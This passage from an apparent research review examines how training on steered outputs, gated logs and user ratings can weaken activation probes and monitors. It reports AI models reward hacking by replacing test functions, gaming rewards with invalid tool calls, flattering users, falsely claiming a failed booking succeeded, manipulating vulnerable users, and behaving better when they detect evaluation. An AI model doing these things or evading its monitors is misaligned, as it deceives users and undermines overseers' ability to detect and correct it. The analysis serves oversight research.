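- A judge model compared the student's answers to ordinary questions with the original model's, looking for the steered behaviour.
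- The researchers measured how well the student predicted new text from the steered teacher.
- At a layer after the steered one, they compared how training had changed the activations with how steering changed them.
- They computed the cosine similarity between the vector and the average change in the student's activations.

By the last three measures, students learned every vector, including the random ones. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 training steps in all cases. The behaviour transferred only when the vector could produce it at runtime. Students of the pirate teacher began to talk like pirates. The vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang had worked in under 20% of the teacher's answers, and they had little effect on the students' style.

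These students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, rank 8 leaves about 57,000 numbers to train instead of 12.8 million. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, students still learned the vectors, but less strongly and less consistently. The cosine similarity was above 0.3 for every trait, and fewer answers showed the behaviour.

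### Hidden preferences as steering vectors

The same account explains much of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They used a system prompt (standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, and student models trained on the teacher's number lists came to prefer owls too. In Blank and colleagues' version with cats, students named the cat as their favourite animal 67.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

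A single vector accounted for most of this effect. Blank and colleagues subtracted the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from those under the cat prompt. Removing the resulting direction while the teacher wrote its lists prevented nearly all of the transfer. Steering the teacher with it instead of using the cat prompt produced lists that passed on the preference. In the trained student, resetting activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference, so something besides the vector also contributes.

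Across 16 animals, a vector's success at runtime predicted whether the preference would transfer (a correlation of 0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect at runtime, and none of those preferences transferred. But this relationship may depend on how the student is trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) used the same Qwen model with rank-1 LoRA and a carefully chosen learning rate, and preferences for rabbits and frogs transferred strongly, in one run each. Either better vectors for these animals would have worked at runtime, or success at runtime only partly predicts what a student can learn.

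### Why training finds the vector

Suppose the original model assigns equal probability to two possible next numbers, and steering raises the probability of one to 60%. No single list would reveal this shift, but a student trained on many lists can lower its loss by learning the new probabilities. The vector causes thousands of such small shifts, so moving the student's activations along the vector improves many predictions at once.

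A short calculation shows why training should push in this direction. Let s(y) be the gradient of log p(y|h) with respect to the activation h, which is the direction that most increases the probability of token y. Over tokens sampled from the unsteered model, s averages to zero. For a small α, adding αv to h multiplies the probability of y by about 1 + α(v·s(y)). Over the steered teacher's tokens, the average of s is therefore about α·E[(v·s)s]. If v has length 1, the component of this push along v is

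α·E[(v·s)²]

With positive α this can't be negative, and it is zero only if v has no effect on the output. The result holds for random vectors too, which fits the finding that students learned them. It also implies that subtracting a vector from the teacher should push the student the other way. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, generally found this in four models. The change in the student was largest around the layers where they steered the teacher.

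The formula gives only one component of the push, and the rest may be much larger. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on lists from the cat-loving teacher pointed weakly along the vector. They concluded that the student could pick up this signal only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a few weights with very large gradients dominate the update. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which lets small but consistent signals accumulate.

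Later results show that Adam helps transfer but isn't necessary for it. With rank-8 LoRA, Feng and colleagues got the cat preference to transfer under SGD from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated for the same number of steps. With Adam, it transferred even from the repeated lists. Morgulis and Hewitt also found transfer under SGD, using 10,000 lists from steered teachers and much higher learning rates.

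*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reported that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, but Feng and colleagues found that this peak disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each rank. The advantage of low-rank training depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 lists, students named the cat 87% of the time after rank-1 training and 3% after full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, transfer was strong at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues suggest that low rank and varied data both favour simple changes to the model, such as a preference for an animal, over memorising individual lists.

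Transfer from steered teachers required less data. When Feng and colleagues repeated Morgulis and Hewitt's setup, 10,000 lists were enough for transfer even under full fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning will keep a steering vector's effect out of the student.

### Why transfer between models is weak

Steering a model with a vector for cats also slightly changes which numbers it tends to generate, in a way that depends on its particular weights. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves the pattern in the numbers. A student with the same starting weights can fit that pattern by moving along the cat direction, but in another model the same numbers may have no connection to cats.

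Blank and colleagues found no clear transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, lists from the 7B model changed the preference for cats by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points in students of other sizes, compared with +65.7 points in a student of the same size.

Larger experiments have found weak transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose variants differ in known ways. For each pairing, they counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

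| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained student models on a million lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none, while Qwen students did so in 57% to 80%.

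This offers little protection for ordinary logs, which contain sentences rather than filtered numbers. Any model can learn a behaviour that the text openly displays. Hidden preferences also transfer between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, probably because the filters miss subtle clues in the wording. When the teacher and student are copies of the same model, even answers to harmless prompts can transfer a change in safety behaviour. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) found that students acquired up to 61% of a steered teacher's loss of refusal from such answers.

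### Distilling a vector on purpose

Some developers deliberately use this effect to make a vector's benefit permanent. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*. They sampled four attempts at each of 512 problems from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They put the attempts that reached a correct answer within 8,192 tokens in one group and all the others, including correct answers that took longer, in a second. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations.

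Here the student writes its own solution, whereas in Blank and colleagues' experiments it copied the teacher's text. A frozen, steered copy of the original model computes next-token probabilities at every position in the solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the steered copy, so the student gets guidance on every token of its own reasoning, including its mistakes. After training, the student works without the steering vector.

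On four sets of competition problems, the student's average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.9%. A similar method, in which the teacher sees a reference solution instead of receiving a vector, reached 69.0%, and reinforcement learning reached 70.8%. Lu and colleagues' method had the highest average on all five models they tested, though its lead on one was only 0.1 points.

The direction of the vector mattered. When the researchers replaced it with a random vector, shuffled its entries or reversed it, accuracy fell as training continued. Given Blank and colleagues' results, the students may have learned these vectors just as readily as the original, without gaining anything useful from them. A vector from only 16 problems still raised accuracy to 70.8%, so finding a useful direction took little data.

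Lu and colleagues describe an earlier method, SafeSteer, that applies the same approach to safety. The student learns from a teacher steered towards refusal, but only on a selected set of safety-related tokens.

### Does later fine-tuning undo steering written into the weights?

Developers can also write some kinds of steering straight into the weights, without a teacher or any training. Suppose a weight matrix W adds Wz to the residual stream, where z is its input. Removing a direction r of length 1 from this output gives

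Wz − r(r·Wz) = (W − rrᵀW)z

where rrᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the component along r. Replacing W with W − rrᵀW therefore has the same effect as removing r at runtime. A partial version weakens the direction, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens it.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, made two such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One suppressed refusal and the other made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights further, either by supervised fine-tuning on a public set of instructions or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The averages were:

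| Measure | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. The same training barely changed refusal in unedited models. The effect on brevity lasted better on average, perhaps because few examples worked against it, but most or all of it disappeared in two of the five models. RLHF used different data and gave a much weaker signal in favour of refusal, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF itself removes less of an edit's effect.

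The edit stayed in the weights even when refusal returned. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of it in any run, so the models must have recovered refusal through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues didn't identify. They suspect that the original direction no longer controls the recovered behaviour, in which case removing that direction again would have little effect. A developer who checks only that the edit is still present could wrongly conclude that it still works.

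### Is any of this an evasion incentive?

Plain imitation trains a student to copy the teacher's text, and the probe has no part in the loss. In the earlier example of a rude comment, suppose steering changes the teacher's replies to 70% polite, 20% toxic and detected by the probe, and 10% toxic but missed. The student's average loss is lowest when it matches these percentages, so it learns to produce the missed toxic replies as often as the teacher did, but no more often. Training would favour replies that the probe misses only if the steered answers were also selected by probe score.

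A probe fitted before a model trains on steered outputs can still fail afterward. If that training adds the same shift, cv, to every activation the probe reads, the probe's value before the sigmoid moves by c(w·v) for every text, where w is the probe's weight vector. Adding cv at runtime would have the same effect. This is an inference from the distillation results, since none of the experiments with steered teachers tested a fixed probe and threshold on the student.

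Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for harmful texts and −2 for harmless ones. A threshold of 0.33 then flags 1% of harmless texts. The developer steers the teacher with −5v to suppress the harmful behaviour, and the student learns a fifth of that, so c = −1. If w·v = 1.2, every score falls by 1.2. The last row shows a shift of the same size in the other direction.

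| Change in score | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1% | 0.998 |
| −1.2 | 68% | 0.02% | 0.998 |
| +1.2 | 99.8% | 13% | 0.998 |

The probe now misses 32% of harmful texts instead of 5%, although training did not reward evading it. It still ranks the texts in the same order, so lowering the threshold by 1.2 would restore the original error rates. Shire and Kim's frozen probes failed in the same way after ordinary model updates.

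Some evidence supports the assumption of a constant shift. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students from Qwen3-VL-8B, which can also read images, on number lists from teachers instructed in their system prompts to love various animals, colours and other things. In 53 of 56 students, activations for unrelated images moved towards those for images of the teacher's favourite. When one constant vector, computed from a student's changes on text, was added to the original model, it produced a shift in the same direction, though about twice as large as the student's own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) likewise found that training on a narrow topic changes activations even on the first few tokens of random text.

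The shift can also appear without a matching change in behaviour. Amjith and colleagues found similar image shifts whether the teacher loved or hated owls, but students of the owl-hating teacher never named the owl as their favourite animal. A probe for a topic could therefore score higher after distillation even if the student has not adopted the teacher's attitude to it.

If v is perpendicular to w, the score doesn't change. Real shifts will be less uniform than the calculation assumes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect often disappears when the test context differs from the training context. If harmful and harmless texts shift by different amounts, their ranking and the AUC can change too. A post from the narrow fine-tuning paper's team reports that mixing in unrelated chat data weakens the shift, so it may also be smaller in practice.

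Edits like those of Glass and colleagues could cause a different failure. If a developer removes a direction from the weights and later training restores the behaviour by another route, a probe that reads only the removed direction would probably still give a low score. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the probe would no longer separate text that shows the behaviour from text that doesn't.

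### Removed or only masked?

Suppose steering stops a teacher model from flattering users, and a student model is trained on the steered teacher's answers. The student may lose the tendency to flatter, or it may keep the tendency and learn a shift that cancels it. Its answers could look the same in both cases, and no experiment has yet distinguished between the two.

Two results suggest that masking is possible. Resetting the learned direction in Blank and colleagues' students removed much of their cat preference, so part of what they had learned was a reversible shift on top of their earlier behaviour. However, these students had gained a preference rather than lost one. In Glass and colleagues' models, refusal returned after training on very few examples, which suggests that the models had kept the ability to refuse. But the researchers had edited the models' weights directly, so the result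 may not apply to a student that learns from steered text.

To test this directly, researchers could train one student on the steered teacher's answers and another on answers that flatter just as little but were written without steering. They could then reverse the learned shift in the first student and see whether flattery returned. They could also train both students on a few flattering answers and compare how quickly each started flattering again.

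Nobody has tested what happens when later training rewards the suppressed behaviour, for example because users give flattering answers higher ratings. If the tendency is only masked, it might return quickly. This could happen in two ways, even if training gives the model no incentive to evade the probe. Training could cancel the learned shift, which would also bring the probe's scores back up, or it could restore flattery through another mechanism and leave the shift in place, so that the old threshold would miss more of the flattery than before.

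## Can refusal logs and user feedback reward avoiding a probe?

Developers often train the next version of a model on records of how people used the current one. If a probe triggers refusals, it changes which answers users see and therefore what those records contain. The probe can affect training if developers drop flagged responses from the data, users rate refusals poorly, or reinforcement learning runs with the probe-triggered refusals switched on.

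### What each route rewards

When developers drop the responses a probe flags and fine-tune on the rest, the new model is simply trained to imitate the remaining responses, as it is when trained on steered outputs. It should produce the bad answers that the probe missed about as often as they appear in the filtered data.

The effect of a poor rating depends on which text the log connects it to. Suppose the gate withholds a model's draft and the user gives the refusal message a thumbs-down. If the rating goes to the refusal message, training makes the model less likely to write refusals and doesn't use the withheld draft. If the rating goes to the draft, it penalizes flagged outputs. A model can avoid that penalty by answering honestly or by giving a bad answer that the probe misses. If another model answers instead, a log that doesn't record the switch would assign the rating to the wrong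 model.

In reinforcement learning with the gate on, a blocked attempt usually fails the task and gets no reward, so the gate acts as a penalty even if the developer never adds one. With the gate off, an output gets the same reward whether or not the probe catches it. Training can still reinforce a bad behaviour that increases reward, but it doesn't favour the cases that the probe misses. A gate that reads only the user's prompt creates less incentive to avoid the probe, because the model's answer can't change the decision about that prompt.

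### A worked example of gated data

Suppose that 98% of a model's outputs are honest, 1.8% are bad and caught by the probe, and 0.2% are bad and missed. If developers remove the caught outputs and train the next model to imitate the rest, its share of bad outputs will be 0.2/98.2, or 0.204%, about a tenth of the original 2%. Repeating the process wouldn't help, because the probe misses all the remaining bad outputs.

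Suppose that bad outputs also earn one extra unit of reward, perhaps because users like them. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.2, the exponential tilt multiplies their odds relative to honest outputs by e^(1/0.2) = e^5, or about 148.4. Without a gate, bad outputs have a weight of 2 × 148.4 = 296.8 against 98 for honest ones, so about 75% of outputs are bad. If developers remove the caught outputs, the weight of the bad ones falls to 0.2 × 148.4 = 29.7. About 23% of outputs are then bad, and the probe misses all of them.

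The table adds two cases in which a caught output loses one unit of reward. This could happen if users rate refusals poorly and the log links those ratings to the withheld drafts.

| Training | Honest | Bad, caught | Bad, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Imitating what passes the gate | 99.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| No extra reward, caught outputs lose a unit | 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
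| Extra reward for bad outputs, no gate | 24.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Extra reward, caught outputs removed | 76.8% | 0% | 23.2% |
| Extra reward, caught outputs lose a unit | 76.7% | 0.01% | 23.2% |

When bad outputs earn no extra reward, the missed ones stay at 0.2% even if training penalises the caught ones. When bad outputs do earn extra reward, the missed ones grow more than a hundredfold, whether developers remove the caught outputs or penalise them. The task reward drives this growth, and the gate determines which bad outputs increase.

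The gate still reduces total bad behaviour from 75% to 23%, but it also removes a warning. If a developer trains without the gate and switches it on afterwards, it will block 68% of outputs, and 23% of the outputs that users see will be bad. If the developer instead removes the caught outputs before training, users will see the same share of bad outputs, but the gate will block nothing, so nothing will alert the developer.

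These figures depend heavily on the probe's accuracy. If the probe missed only one bad output in a thousand, missed outputs would rise from 0.002% to just 0.3% of all outputs. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy and that the probe always classifies a given output the same way. In practice, training might end before it samples a rare missed output, or run long enough to shift the activations and create new misses.

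### Cursor's discarded tool calls

Dropping outputs has a different effect in reinforcement learning, where each update depends on how an output's reward compares with the average. When developers drop an output, no update directly raises or lowers its probability, so training in effect treats it as average. In the worked example, the rewarded bad outputs raise the average reward of the remaining outputs to about 0.23, which puts honest outputs below average. Giving caught outputs that average reward in the tilt formula more than doubles their share, to 4.3%, even though no update rewards them, and puts missed outputs at 22.2%.

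Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran into a practical version of this problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its Composer model on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version every five hours.

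Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from its training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

This data filter checked whether tool calls were valid and, unlike a probe, did not read the model's activations. It caught the broken calls, as designed. Composer gained by triggering the filter, whereas in the worked example bad outputs gain by evading the probe. A developer who drops flagged responses from reinforcement learning could see either effect. If most honest attempts at a task earn a negative reward, a flagged and discarded output avoids the penalty that an honest failure would get.

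In a second case, Composer could avoid a penalty without any data being discarded. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are often useful, but the reward did not penalize asking too many. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such problems easier to find, because real users complain when a model games its reward, whereas on a simulated benchmark the model just gets a higher score.

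Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses a similar filter for length. Some developers exclude answers from the training update if they exceed the maximum length, so training doesn't penalize the model when an overlong answer fails. The report cites one earlier study in which this made answers grow too quickly, and others with mixed results. Cursor saw no benefit from the filter in small tests and kept the overlong answers in.

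### Penalising or screening out flagged code

No published experiment appears to have traced how a deployed activation probe's decisions affect the training of a later model. The closest tests use a probe during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where a model can get a high reward without doing the intended task (reward hacking).

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let its code replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with no safeguard, it successfully exploited the loophole in 79%. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway.

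The researchers then compared two ways to use a monitor during training, a penalty and screening. The penalty lowered a flagged answer's reward by the amount a correct solution earned, while screening dropped flagged answers from the update. They tested several monitors, running each combination of monitor and method three times. With perfect labels, the hacking rate stayed near 0% under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening.

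The probe had an AUC of 0.99 before training. When it was used as a penalty, with no gradient passing through it, hacking stayed at 0% in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. A penalty based on labels that were 90% accurate, with random errors, did worse. One of its three runs learned the hack, which brought average hacking to 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may also respond to early signs of hacking. When the probe was used for screening, one of the three runs learned to hack.

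The language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training. Its penalties still limited hacking, but two of its three screening runs failed. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

Only a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. In the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end of training, while in the others it fell slightly or rose. Each possible evasive behaviour appeared in only one or two runs, too few to rule out other causes. For example, in the probe run that failed under screening, the probe came to flag more than half of the answers, leaving so few in each update that a handful of missed hacks could dominate it.

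The larger 2026 study by Wong and colleagues gave less encouraging results. It used ten runs per condition, 400 training steps and a probe trained on general examples of deception, such as sycophancy and deliberate underperformance. In a test on the coding task, this probe caught only 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of other answers. In most runs with a penalty, the model learned to hack anyway. It first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score for the same text only after hacking had become common.

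Screening with the probe caused no such shift, but hacking still occurred in cases the probe already missed. This matches the worked example, where removing the caught outputs means the missed ones can become more common, even though the probe scores any given text the same as before.

The two studies differ in the probe's training data, its design and the length of training, so comparing them can't isolate one cause, though the training data probably matters. The 2025 probe was trained on answers from models that already hacked in this environment. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to hacks from three earlier runs and used it as a penalty on a somewhat easier set of problems, it suppressed hacking. Its average score for the same text still fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 in new runs, but didn't change when they repeated the three runs that had supplied its training data.

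The pattern of a monitor's errors also mattered. Labels with random errors that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors have no consistent pattern for training to exploit.

In this environment, a correct answer earns 3 points and working code earns 0.5. With a 90%-accurate monitor and a 3-point penalty, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt with a chance p of success earns 0.5 + 3p − 0.3, where 0.3 is the expected penalty from false alarms. Hacking therefore earns more whenever p is below 20%. By the time hacking typically emerged, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt would earn 1.25 points on average, more than a hack. With the same monitor, hacking would still earn more on problems hard enough to bring p below 20%.

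### Damage without bad behaviour, and filters that are too narrow

False alarms can create pressure to avoid the probe even when a model never misbehaves. In one of the 2026 runs, Wong and colleagues set a low threshold, and the probe flagged about 60% of answers early in training. No hacking took hold, so these were false alarms. By the end the probe flagged almost nothing, which looked like success, but in tests it caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%.

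This result matters for refusal logs because gates also block harmless requests. If users rate those refusals poorly and the ratings count against the withheld answers, training could move harmless text away from whatever the probe detects. The probe might then miss harmful text too, even though nobody rewarded harmful behaviour. The evidence comes from a single run with an unusually sensitive threshold, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

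Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and its maximum was twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed. The model stopped attempting the problems because trivial or meaningless answers drew little or no penalty. Like Composer's broken tool calls, these useless outputs carried less risk of a penalty than an honest attempt.

Screening sometimes failed even with perfect labels. In four of ten runs, hacking still emerged even though the filter removed every hack. The filter counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the function, and hacks became more common too. Similarly, a gate that perfectly detects one harmful act could leave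 the steps that prepare for it in the logs.

### A case where the monitor held

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports much better results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers trained their monitor before the model had learned to hack. They used GPT-OSS's activations as it processed examples of hacking and honest problem-solving written by another language model. At each token, the monitor compresses the activations so far into a short summary and scores it for hacking.

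The probe flagged every hacked answer among 553 answers from a version of the model that had since learned to hack. It also flagged 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning about exploits. Using the probe to steer that version at runtime reduced hacking from 37.5% to 0% on 64 problems. The model still solved all 12 problems it had previously solved without hacking, plus two more, but it left more problems unanswered.

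During training, the researchers penalised tokens the monitor flagged. Heavily flagged answers also lost their reward for passing the tests, as an answer blocked by a gate would. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs for 720 steps, twice as long as the training that had originally produced it. The models also solved more new problems honestly than models trained without a monitor. Using a linear probe as the monitor worked about as well.

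After this training, the main monitor still detected nearly all of a set of known hacks. When the researchers instead added the monitor's score to the loss and let gradients pass through the monitor, it no longer flagged the known hacks by step 720. This difference is consistent with the earlier findings on direct and indirect pressure.

High probe accuracy is a plausible reason why Ustaomeroglu and Qu succeeded where most of the 2026 Qwen runs with a penalty failed. In the worked example, the extra reward has almost nothing to amplify when the probe misses very little. But the studies also used different models, tasks and penalties.

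Both studies also scored new answers at every step. But a developer who trains once on old logs from a deployed gate can reinforce only the misses already in those logs. Frequent retraining narrows this difference, and a five-hour cycle like Cursor's is close to continuous reinforcement learning.

### Training on user ratings

In the worked example, most of the damage comes from an extra reward for bad outputs, which user ratings can supply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

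OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the effect came from ratings alone.

User feedback served as a training reward and also influenced the decision to release the model. In a small trial, users seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. OpenAI's account involves no probe or gate, so it is evidence that user feedback can influence training and deployment, but not that this influence favours models that avoid a probe.

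An earlier experiment combined ratings with a filter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told of it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

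In simulated therapy conversations, some users gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and encouraged harmful habits mainly in them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average over all conversations would barely show this change.

The researchers then had language models judge the conversations, using their text rather than model activations, and removed the problematic ones from the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others, as expected from the worked example when a filter misses part of a rewarded behaviour. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, yet it improved scores on safety tests. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers,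 so the rates of harmful behaviour are weak evidence of how often it would occur with real users.

A gate combined with user ratings would have the same structure. Users could rate only the answers that the gate lets through, so any extra approval for bad answers would go entirely to those the probe misses.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

The worked example implies that the problem disappears if the filter misses nothing, but there are exceptions. *Steering RL Training* and its successor found some when the definition of a hack was too narrow. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes another, where a model learned to cheat from answers that had passed the filter.

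The experiment used coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. Then they trained the model on these answers without the system prompt.

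The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as after ordinary training on hacks alone. When the researchers kept the original prompt in the training data, training on the same honest answers reduced hacking, so the increase depended on the mismatch between the two prompts.

The reasoning before each answer probably explains much of the effect. Half of the selected answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Training on these answers without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. Some of the effect may have come from patterns that only a copy of the same model picks up, as in steering vector distillation. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, but other OpenAI models trained on the same answers also hacked more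 than they did after standard training.

The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. It could still occur if a developer steers a model or adds hidden instructions as a runtime safeguard and later trains on the logged answers without that intervention, because the model would again be trained under different conditions from those in which it answered. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* corrects for this mismatch by giving each token a limited weight in the update, based on how likely the unsteered model was to produce it and how the researchers had steered the answer. Developers can make such a correction only if their logs record the intervention.

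A gate that checks only final answers would pass every example in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. A probe that also read activations during the reasoning might flag some of them, but the experiment didn't include such a probe. Dropping the flagged examples might also remove cases in which the model considered cheating and rejected it.

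## How can developers keep a runtime probe independent of training?

A probe is independent of training when its scores affect neither the weights nor the choice of model to release. This is hard to maintain because developers will want to fix any problem the probe reveals, and each fix lets the probe's scores influence the next model. How much independence the probe loses depends on how developers respond when a model fails the test.

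### Testing models versus training them to pass

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott compared two ways of using an alignment test. Suppose 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Among 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned models, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

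If developers instead penalise the model for failing the test and train it until it passes, the probability can drop back to 10%. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. A small change to the weights is then enough to make the model pass while it stays misaligned.

These numbers may be too generous. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to just 2%. He claims only that developers who detect misalignment can discard the model and try another method, so they don't have to choose between halting development and training against the detector. But discarding models is expensive. In his main example, 18% of candidates pass, so developers need 5.6 full training runs on average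 to get one that passes.

The example also depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that there were a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who kept trying would eventually get a pass in either case, so the model that passed would be aligned only 10% of the time, and their only warning would be a long run of failures before the pass.

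Training on the test can work as well as holding it out, or better. The odds that a model is aligned after it passes equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 times a ratio of 9 give even odds. If training on the test made 40% of models aligned but cut the ratio to 1.5, the result would be the same. Training on the test gives better odds if it raises the prior odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. The assumption about neighbouring weights is equivalent to assuming that it won't.

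After a failure, developers usually adjust the method that failed and test again rather than pick a new one at random, which makes selection more like training. Suppose developers keep adjusting a misaligned model until it passes, and each successful adjustment either fixes the problem or hides it from the test.

| Response to a failed test | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| Discard the model and pick another method at random | 50% |
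| Adjust it, with fixing and hiding equally likely | about 50% |
| Adjust it, with hiding nine times as likely as fixing | 18% |
| Train against the test until the model passes | 10% |

In the third row, 9 of 100 candidates are aligned and pass at once. Another is aligned but fails at first, and adjustments are assumed to leave it aligned. Adjustments also fix about 8 of the 81 misaligned candidates that fail, for a total of 18 aligned candidates. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation involves some such adjustment, but expects it to stay much closer to random search than gradient descent is.

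How often developers fix a problem rather than hide it from the probe probably depends on how much detail they see. If they know only that a model failed, they have to work on likely causes, whereas seeing which prompts set off the probe lets them keep adjusting the model until those prompts no longer do.

### Steering during evaluation

Some models recognise tests and behave better during them, which makes good test results a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a model with this problem. They trained a language model on documents stating that it writes type hints (optional notes in Python code about kinds of data) during evaluations but not in deployment, and on others stating that a certain cue always means a test. They then reinforced type hints in evaluation settings through expert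 iteration, which trains a model on its own successful answers. The finished model wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it behave in tests as it would in deployment.

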